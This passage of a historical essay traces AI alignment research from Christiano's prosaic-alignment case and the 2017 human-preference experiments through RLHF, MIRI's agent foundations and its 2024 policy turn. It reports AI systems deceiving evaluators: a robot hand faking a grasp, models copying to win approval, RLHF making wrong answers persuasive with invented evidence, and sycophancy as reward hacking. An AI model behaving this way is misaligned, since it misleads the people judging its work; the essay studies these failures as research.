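Christiano also took timelines into account. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrived within 15 years as it was if AGI arrived later, because less research would have been done by then and each extra hour would add more. AGI that arrived so soon was also more likely to be prosaic. If a researcher gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years, whatever her median date, Christiano's weighting makes that possibility account for 53 per cent of the expected value of her work. If she raises the chance to 20 per cent, its share rises to 71 per cent. A shorter timeline therefore strengthens her case for studying current methods, but the case was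 already good when she thought early AGI unlikely.

MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that AGI would have a lot in common with existing learning systems. But some MIRI researchers thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Success with existing systems might also be misleading. In MIRI's machine-learning research agenda from the same year, Taylor and colleagues (2016) required any solution to work on systems much more capable than those of the day. A method would fail this test if it worked only because the system had not discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. For example, a cleaning robot may leave its camera uncovered only because it has never found out that covering it earns reward, so its good behaviour doesn't show what a more capable robot would do.

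Christiano agreed that methods had to keep working as systems improved, and had written about this requirement in 2015. But he did not think anyone could be confident that prosaic alignment was infeasible. Showing that would require ruling out every possible approach, and no argument came close to doing so. If it was impossible, he added, researchers should find out as early as they could, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

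He also proposed a way to supervise systems more capable than people. A person who can consult several copies of a trusted model can judge harder work than a person alone, and those judgements can train a slightly better model. Copies of the better model then help supervise the next one. Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that training a system to do something usually produces a system that mostly does it, with some strange exceptions, and that these exceptions could build up. If each of 20 rounds had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the intended behaviour, for instance, the chance that all of them did would be only 36 per cent.

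Christiano's argument was a good reason to start work on the learning systems of 2016, but much weaker evidence that the work would succeed. Experiments on those systems could not answer the objection, though they could show which methods failed early.

### The backflip experiment

For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program could learn such a task from people's choices between short video clips. The six researchers, including Amodei and Legg, came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Their experiment was an early attempt at scalable oversight.

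Their method had three parts, which ran at the same time:

- An agent acted in a simulated world and used ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its predicted reward.
- People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call a pair equal or say that they could not compare it.
- A second network, the reward predictor, learnt to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour that people chose.

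The agent never received the real score, only the reward predictor's estimate of what people would like. To train the predictor, the team needed a rule that connected rewards with choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards over the first and second clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters, as with the Elo ratings of Go programs. The team measured the predictor's error on the same logarithmic scale as an image network's. In this example, the error is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training then raises the predicted reward for the chosen clip and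 lowers it for the other, with a larger adjustment when the choice is surprising.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so the team assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. This changes the 73 per cent in the example to 71 per cent and caps the prediction at 95 per cent. To save effort, the team also trained several predictors at once and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

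The table shows the main results with human evaluators.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better than training on the real score in *Enduro*, worse in several others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright each time |
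| Running on one leg, with a two-legged robot | 800 | Succeeded |
| Driving level with other cars in *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the time |

The Atari games were the same seven that DeepMind had used in 2013. In *Enduro*, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely learns what earns points. The human evaluators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which made the task easier to learn. In *Qbert*, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

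The backflip tested the method's purpose better than a game did, because a game already has a score. One of the researchers made the 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the robot that used it flipped less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons.

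The experiments were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. People had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

The method could also teach an agent to fool its evaluators. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learnt to put itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

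A different failure occurred in the table-tennis game *Pong* when people gave feedback only at the start of training. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained in *Learning through human feedback* that the reward predictor then had to estimate rewards for situations no person had judged. The agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely because the predictor assigned this a higher reward than winning or losing the point.

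More feedback prevented the failure in *Pong*, but it would have made the robot hand worse, because every person who mistook the trick for a real grasp would have reinforced the trick. The hand was a small, harmless case of the problem that worried MIRI's researchers. The developers could correct it because they understood the task better than the robot did, but they might not have that advantage over a more capable system. Amodei acknowledged in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments.

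### From robots to language models

Christiano moved to OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method from the backflip experiment to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights.

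Evaluators now chose the best of four pieces of text. A language model that pursues predicted approval without restraint can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so the team subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π* / *ρ*)

Here *r* is the predicted approval for a text, *π* is the probability the model now gives that text, and *ρ* is the probability the original model gave it. The team chose *β*, which sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and the model is now 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a summary, that summary loses 0.69 points.

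The method worked well for style. After only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's vivid descriptions to the original's 86 per cent of the time. Summaries were more difficult, and even with 60,000 comparisons the model became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the text, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Evaluators preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better.

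The advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, they found no false statements in 29 of the copier's, compared with 19 from a model trained on human-written examples. But they had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. They had told the evaluators to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. Some evaluators had probably realised that looking for copied sentences was a quick way to check accuracy. The model learnt to do what the evaluators rewarded, which was different from what the researchers wanted.

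OpenAI's next attempt fixed much of this by managing the evaluators better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the evaluators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Evaluators agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team used models of the same kind as GPT-3 and more than 64,000 comparisons.

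Training a model with human feedback improved its summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to the original human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. People tended to prefer longer summaries, but length explained only part of the difference.

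The team also measured what happened as they optimised a model harder for the reward predictor's scores. People at first liked the resulting summaries more, then less. Eventually the scores ran opposite to people's real preferences, a measurable example of Goodhart's law.

Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated by longer-term risks. A bad summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They particularly wanted to extend the method to work that people cannot easily judge, perhaps by training other models to help judge it.

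The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of building chatbots. By 2023 developers were using it to train GPT-4, Claude and many of their rivals. Later research confirmed that the problem of the robot hand persisted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. RLHF hardly improved the answers, but it made wrong ones more persuasive. People accepted 41 per cent of the wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after it. On programming problems, where they had ten minutes, the figure rose by 18 percentage points. The model had learnt to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually try.

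Another limit is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes it as a form of reward hacking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the training makes it worse. When evaluators prefer answers that agree with them, the reward predictor learns that preference and the training strengthens it. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake in 30 per cent of its answers, and the predictor scores those answers one point higher than answers that correct it. If the training multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.72 for each extra point, the share of sycophantic answers rises to 54 per cent. Shapira and colleagues found such gaps in reward were common.

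Christiano's case still looks reasonable after these results. A method from 2017 worked on systems thousands of times larger, which some sceptics of early safety research would not have expected. The method still has its main weakness, which matters more now that people use the systems for work they cannot check.

### New teams and new money

By June 2017, both companies behind the backflip experiment had safety teams. Leike and colleagues mentioned a DeepMind team "dedicated to technical AI Safety", and OpenAI described the experiment as typical of its safety team's work and invited readers to apply for jobs. Five years earlier, most people who wanted to work full-time on the risks of advanced AI had to join MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

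Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. One of its early ideas was to treat alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues described their experiment as a special case of this game, in which the person can only state preferences between clips.

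Even the Future of Humanity Institute, known for its philosophers, began experimenting with Atari games. In 2017 its researchers had people watch a program learn to play and block its catastrophic moves, then trained another program to do the blocking. They concluded that the approach would not scale to harder problems, a useful result that a purely theoretical study could hardly have produced.

The table lists the grants from this period for which this history has figures.

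| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 37 projects | About $7 million |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | About $5.5 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

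The OpenAI grant came to $10 million a year. MIRI planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017, up from $1.75 million the year before. The comparison overstates the change, because OpenAI could spend its grant on any of its work, most of which was not safety research, and the Berkeley centre did theory as well as experiments. But funding for people working on learning systems had clearly overtaken funding for agent foundations.

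After *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI spent less time trying to interest AI researchers in general and more time building relationships with those it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. By 2017 it had a joint research project with DeepMind.

### Explaining the shift

Shorter timelines explain only part of this move. They were one reason for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and for the high priority that Karnofsky gave to AI risk, and Christiano used the chance of early AGI as one of several premises. But *Concrete Problems* did not mention timelines, and machine-learning researchers could want more safety work without changing their own timelines. In the 2016 survey, nearly half wanted this work to have a higher priority, though their combined forecast still put HLMI decades away.

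The arrival of systems capable enough to test ideas on better explains the kind of research people chose. Researchers had already tried learning from human comparisons in 2012 and 2014, on much simpler tasks such as controlling a machine with four moving parts. By 2017, deep reinforcement learning had made it possible to attempt a backflip. Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because earlier agents were too simple to cause much trouble. OpenAI's team then kept its research close to what the latest systems could do, moving from Atari to GPT-2 within seven months of GPT-2's announcement and to models like GPT-3 within four months of GPT-3's.

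But the experiments mattered to the risk community only if advanced AI would resemble the systems in them. Someone who expected AGI to have an entirely unfamiliar design would have learnt little about its safety from an agent that played *Pong*. The successes of deep learning had made it much easier to believe that advanced AI would resemble these systems.

Much of the shift also came from new people. *Concrete Problems* and the backflip paper were written mostly by machine-learning researchers, who would naturally approach safety by training something and measuring the result. MIRI's 2017 publications were still mostly about decision theory and logic. The field could therefore become more experimental without many theorists changing their minds. Christiano is an important exception, since he came from theory and published detailed reasons for working on current methods.

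Funding helped the new groups grow, but it probably did not set their direction. Amodei and colleagues published their agenda, *Concrete Problems*, before Open Philanthropy made its grants to Berkeley and OpenAI, and DeepMind could pay for its own team. The Future of Life Institute's grants came earlier, however, and one supported Christiano while he was working on the paper. Funders and researchers also influenced each other, since Karnofsky took advice from some of the people whose field he was funding. The research agenda, the forecasts and the funding therefore did not develop independently.

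Shorter timelines do not appear to have been the main cause of this move. If they had been, the people whose dates moved should have changed their research more than those whose dates stayed the same. Legg's median date never moved, but by 2017 he had co-authored safety experiments on learning agents. By then he had the kind of concrete system he once said safety research needed. MIRI's staff did shorten their timelines, but they had already been moving towards machine learning for other reasons.

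## Why confidence in foundational theory declined

While OpenAI and DeepMind were training agents with human feedback, MIRI was still working on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. It had originally planned to finish a theory of safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in their main research programme, and in 2024 MIRI put political work ahead of research. Shorter timelines contributed to this, but Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted since 2016 that the theory would apply to learning systems, however much time MIRI had to develop it.

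### The 2014 agenda

MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014 and named it "agent foundations" in 2016. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed a supporting paper for each of six problems. Four of them, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", were how an ideal agent should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and reason about agents smarter than itself. The other two were how to build an AI that accepts correction and how an AI could learn what people value.

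In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used a 2002 experiment to explain why they did not want to rely on testing. An evolutionary program was meant to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but it instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick. A system smarter than its designers could find far stranger ones, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of why a design would behave well outside its tests.

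### How an agent can trust its successor

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether to run a new version. Suppose a cautious agent acts only after proving, in some formal system of logic, that the action is safe. It designs a successor that follows the same rule in the same system but thinks faster. The agent cannot check everything the successor will do, because a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter than itself. The agent therefore has to reason generally that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, so all its actions will be safe.

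To reach that conclusion, the formal system must prove that anything it can prove is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. For any statement *A*, a system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true" only if it can already prove *A*. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which states "if *L* is provable, then *A*".

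1. Suppose *L* is provable. The system can then prove that *L* is provable, and combining this with what *L* states, it can prove *A*.
2. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *L* is provable, then *A* is provable".
3. Suppose it also trusts its proofs of *A*, so that it accepts "if *A* is provable, then *A*". It can now prove "if *L* is provable, then *A*".
4. But that sentence is *L*. The system has proved *L*, it can verify that it has done so, and therefore it proves *A*.

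The statement *A* could be "this action is safe" or "1 = 2". A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove any statement, so its proofs of safety would be worthless. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own, but every generation is then weaker than the last. If the first agent starts with a hundred levels of trust, the levels run out after a hundred generations. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways around this. In one, the formal system contains an unspecified number *k*. An agent may rely on its successor's proofs as long as *k* is above zero, and the conclusions it draws apply to a value of *k* one lower. People studying the system from outside can show that *k* may be as large as they like. But it is unclear what *k* would mean to a real agent, or why the agent should believe *k*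 is large.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the problem as one part of making an intelligence explosion safe. If the first AI redesigns itself many times, the result depends on how well it reasons about its later versions. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that a practical AI would seldom use formal proof, but they thought it might require something close to proof before a change as dangerous as redesigning itself. Some of the same difficulties had reappeared in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

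### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, but not uncertainty about what follows from things already known. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it. An AI has the same problem when it knows a program's code but has no time to work out what the program will do.

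*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A slow process keeps proving theorems while traders look for mispriced shares. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The criterion considers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

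Suppose a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" costs 5 cents for one large *n* after another. A trader who cannot predict the digits can still buy every share. About one in ten pays out $1, so the trader gains 5 cents a share on average and the profits grow without limit. To satisfy the criterion, the price has to settle near 10 cents. If a share in a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1, without knowing what the statement means.

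The criterion also prevents the market from becoming certain that a statement is false when nobody could ever disprove it. If the price falls towards zero, a trader can buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5 and so on. Together, these purchases cost at most $1, but they give the trader an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 if the statement is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that such prices exist by describing an algorithm that computes them. It combines the traders into one and finds prices at which that combined trader would not buy or sell anything. Each day it includes more traders.

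Earlier writers had proposed many properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17, some of which conflict with one another, and proved that their algorithm has 12. They had designed it only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed. One of the ten is that the algorithm expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. This kind of self-trust avoids the usual paradoxes, so the result was also relevant to the problem of successors.

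Logical induction was a real advance on a question philosophers had discussed since at least 1950, but it was far from a usable method. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm wastes computation and has no way to prioritize questions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that might take are weak. An engineer could not use it to check whether an AI's beliefs about a particular plan were reasonable.

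### How the theory was meant to help

Soares and Fallenstein compared their work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, which isn't true of chess moves. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers learned from Shannon's description what a practical program should approximate. AlphaGo's tree search approximated the same ideal for Go.

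Soares and Fallenstein hoped to give general intelligence a foundation of this sort. Engineers would still build the AI with rough, practical methods, but they could say exactly what problem those methods were meant to solve, rather than having to trust their intuitions. MIRI later called this aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident (MIRI, 2018). Its favourite comparison was with the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled notebooks with correct intuitions about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

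The chess example is good evidence that an impractical ideal can be useful, but it gives less reason to expect theory to come before working systems. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that in many fields people had built working devices before anyone understood them, and they feared the same would happen with AI. It had already happened in image recognition, where researchers trained AlexNet without a theory of why it worked so well.

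According to the agenda, the theory would lead to better designs whether advanced AI came "in ten years or in one hundred years". The reasons for wanting the theory applied in both cases, but it was much less likely to be ready in time if advanced AI came in ten years.

### A race between theory and AGI

Suppose a theory of safe AI needs 25 years of work, and AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median date for AGI is *m* years away, the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves every *m* years. The chance that the theory is ready first is then

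*P* = 2^(−25/*m*)

In 2013 Shulman's median was about 67 years away and Yudkowsky's about 22. The table uses both, along with a ten-year timeline. MIRI never published a date for finishing the theory, so the 25-year figure is only an illustration. The last column therefore assumes that the theory, like AI, could arrive in any year, with a median of 25 years. If the median AI timeline is *m* years, the chance that the theory comes first is *m*/(*m* + 25).

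| Years to median date for AGI | Theory takes exactly 25 years | Theory could arrive in any year |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 77% | 73% |
| 22 | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 18% | 29% |

Someone who moves from the first row to the third should look for shorter projects. On Shulman's timeline, a 25-year programme has a 77 per cent chance of finishing. To have the same chance, a researcher with a median of 22 years needs a programme that takes about eight years, and one with a median of ten years needs a programme that takes less than four.

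The model leaves out several things that would improve the odds. A partial theory may still be useful, and logical induction came less than two years after the agenda. More researchers might speed up the work. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that people would need only enough theory to build a minimal trustworthy AI, which could then help develop the rest.

The table's figures also leave out other factors that lower the odds. Developers would need time to turn a finished theory into a working system, and a rival could build AGI without using the theory. The biggest assumption is that a finished theory would apply to whatever kind of AGI arrived. If the theory fits only some designs, its chance of helping is smaller than any figure in the table.

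### MIRI's own scores

In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and planned to spend about half of its research time on it (*New paper*, 2016). Taylor and colleagues set out eight research areas for the agenda. Some were about giving a system the right objective, and others were about limiting the harm if the objective turned out to be wrong.

MIRI's change was not a response to failing theory. In the same announcement, MIRI promised a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" within weeks, which was logical induction. It also announced the new agenda before saying publicly that its researchers' timelines had shortened.

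Each year, Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas and later graded the results from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The table gives the figures from MIRI's 2017 strategy update.

| Area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world models | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about successors | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
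| Tolerating designers' errors | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

MIRI's progress met or beat its predictions in all three areas of pure theory in both years. It fell furthest short in error tolerance, which includes making an AI accept correction. MIRI classed most of its new machine-learning work under either error tolerance or specifying values. By its own standards, MIRI did better at the mathematics of ideal agents than at problems closer to a working system.

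These grades are one organisation's opinion of its own work. Each depends only on the year's largest single result, so ten modest results earn no more than one. The predictions for 2017 covered only public work, and MIRI was about to put many of its researchers' hours into private projects, so the low predictions are not simply a sign of pessimism.

### What the reviewers thought

In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research with the help of four technical advisers and eight outside academics. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for the review, all on highly reliable agent design and four of them on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy concluded that a bright graduate student working without supervision might have produced as much in one to three years. Only one paper, on how proof-checking software can reason about itself, clearly impressed its reviewer.

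The review had weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what extra money would buy. MIRI had not yet written up its best result, logical induction, so none of the outside academics saw it, and its only two reviews came from people close to Open Philanthropy. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress. That prediction came true, but it doesn't show whether the progress was real, because MIRI expected the same reaction either way.

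One of those two reviewers was Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. In his own assessment, published in 2017, he agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in an advanced AI's design would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 10 per cent chance that highly reliable agent design would greatly help people build safe AI, even if the theory matured.

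Dewey started from roughly a 25 per cent chance that the theory would apply to early advanced systems. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent from 2000. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for a much larger benefit. He lowered his estimate to about 20 per cent because he thought the agenda had attracted surprisingly few supporters among AI researchers.

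Dewey made the last reduction, from 20 to 10 per cent, because of a rival approach. Following Christiano, he thought developers could train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. The AI could then reach a disastrous decision only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. He expected this to work with almost any early advanced AI because it suited the learning methods already in use. He was right about that, since developers now train chatbots with human feedback. But the chatbots' tendency to persuade people of wrong answers suggests that he trusted human approval too much.

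Dewey assumed that the theory was already mature, so his 10 per cent estimate did not account for slow progress. If a 25-year programme has a 10 per cent chance of being useful once finished, its chance of helping in time is about 8 per cent on Shulman's timeline and 5 per cent on Yudkowsky's. With a 50 per cent chance of being useful, the figures would be about 39 and 23 per cent. The disagreement about whether the theory would apply therefore mattered more than the 45-year difference in median dates. The two questions are also connected, because Dewey, like Open Philanthropy's advisers, thought the theory especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon.

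Soares replied that MIRI was worried about decisions that look small at first and are hard to reverse later, and was not trying to prove AI programs free of errors. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also pointed to Bayesian probability, an ideal that machine-learning researchers seldom compute exactly but often use to justify practical methods. Bayes is a good example of useful theory, but his theorem appeared in 1763, which is discouraging for researchers who need results soon.

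MIRI's supporters expected different things from the theory. Some hoped for precise mathematics from which engineers could build an AI, and Dewey's point about axioms is a strong objection to that hope. Others wanted only clearer concepts that would help engineers anticipate and explain failures. His evidence is weaker against the second hope, but outsiders also find it harder to tell whether concepts have become clearer.

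*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a response to the assessment, quoted another argument for funding research that would probably fail. The safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wanted the field to spread its efforts over many possible assumptions, and MIRI relied on a combination that no other group was exploring. Dewey partly agreed. Because few others would fund or pursue this work, he favoured supporting enough of it to find out whether he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. Open Philanthropy increased its support later that year but kept its reservations on record. The dispute continued, and five years later *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) called the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

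### The private programme of 2017

MIRI began a new set of projects in 2017 and described them in general terms in November 2018. They had the same purpose as agent foundations but used software experiments as well as mathematics. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, on which all deep learning depends. MIRI wanted a method that was equally general in finding good solutions but that people could understand from the start. The method did not need to be faster or cheaper than deep learning, and Soares acknowledged that it would not soon handle tasks such as classifying pictures of cats.

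The older research remained a major focus alongside the new programme and overlapped with it. Soares reported that he had come across a solution to the original version of the successor problem while working mainly on the new projects. MIRI also expected the new programme to grow more easily, because good engineers could contribute to the software, while agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

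Christiano wanted to align known methods. MIRI also took the success of deep learning seriously, but it drew almost the opposite conclusion. It thought AGI built on such methods would stay too opaque to align, even after major progress in making current systems more reliable. Soares warned that gradient descent might produce a capable system whose internal aims differed from the ones its developers had trained it for. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, such as when people use birth control.

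This made MIRI's race harder than the one in the table. The new methods had to be ready before AGI, and a leading developer also had to choose them over methods that already worked.

In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made a case for releasing them. It worried mainly that an insight about safe AI might also help people build AI faster. Some insights would be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds and makes results more trustworthy without speeding anything up. Others might be like probability theory, which isn't strictly needed to run an image classifier but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind an insight would be. Its researchers also said that they thought more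 freely when they did not have to consider the consequences of publishing each idea.

Soares wrote that haste was essential and that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning. But MIRI's secrecy was partly a precaution in case AGI was still far away, and its fear of speeding up AI did not come from short timelines. If deep learning was already close to AGI, new theory would have little time to influence anyone's products, and keeping it private would matter less. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

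MIRI openly acknowledged that keeping most of its work private would reduce outside criticism, make recruits harder to find and judge, and give donors less information. Anyone else trying to assess its approach faced the same lack of information, and Open Philanthropy had already found the public papers hard to evaluate in 2016.

### The verdict of 2020

In December 2020, MIRI reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the programme (MIRI, 2020). Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A year earlier, MIRI had still described the progress as steady, though it was disappointed by the concrete results.

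The verdict applied to the research MIRI had started in 2017, in particular the attempt to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Agent foundations research was not included, and it continued. Soares and several colleagues still had some hope for the theory behind the failed programme, and some staff were trying to rescue it.

Soares did not know why MIRI's work had failed. He thought that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the problem might be inherently hard, or that the underlying theory might be wrong. He said timing was "part of the reason" he lost hope, because the work seemed too slow given how far off he thought AGI might be and how difficult he thought alignment was. He thought a field working to a deadline should drop a slow project and look for one that might still succeed.

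Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over four times its 2016 budget, although the pandemic accounted for some of the increase. The secrecy makes the other explanations hard to test. Outsiders never saw the three years of work, so they cannot tell whether it ran into a flaw that a good critic would have spotted in the first year.

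MIRI had not adopted the kind of research that OpenAI and DeepMind were doing, either. Losing confidence in one approach had made its leaders less confident overall. They remained "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals and did not expect their next projects to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

Meanwhile, public theoretical work continued. MIRI picked out two projects from 2020 as the most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames dropped the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and treated that boundary as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism dealt with an agent whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. A practical AI will nearly always be in this position, because the world is too complicated for it to represent exactly.

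### Theory after MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It still planned to support some technical alignment work, but had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

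This decision depended on timing much more clearly than the changes of 2016 did. In the earlier formula, MIRI had stopped trying to shorten the 25-year programme and was trying to lengthen *m*, the median time to AGI. If an international agreement raised *m* from ten years to thirty, the chance of a 25-year programme finishing first would rise from 18 to 56 per cent. A small organisation has little chance of bringing about such an agreement. But by 2024 MIRI also rated its chances of finishing the theory as very low, and more time would help every other approach to alignment too.

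Theoretical work can now be justified even if it is unlikely to succeed. Nobody has shown that more experiments of the same kind will remove the known weakness of training on human approval. A small group of theorists costs little compared with the experimental teams, and its work would be valuable if those teams stopped making progress or if AGI took longer than expected. This reasoning does not justify returning theory to the central place it had in the field in 2013.

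Results since then have been modest. In March 2025, Abram Demski, who had worked on these problems at MIRI, returned to the question of trusting a successor in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). The three started from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and looked for conditions under which such an agent would not want to change itself.

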